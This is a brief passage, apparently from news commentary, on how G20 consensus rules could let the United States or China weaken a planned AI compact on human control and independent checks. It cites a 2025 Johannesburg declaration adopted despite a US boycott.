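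The G20 normally adopts its declarations by consensus, so either Trump or Xi could block or weaken the text. Human control, which Xi already supports in principle, is also the easiest part to word without committing anyone to anything. Independent checks would require more of both countries, and negotiators would be most likely to weaken that part. The other members could go ahead without the United States, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025 when they adopted a declaration despite an American boycott, but their compact wouldn't bind the country where most of the leading developers are based.
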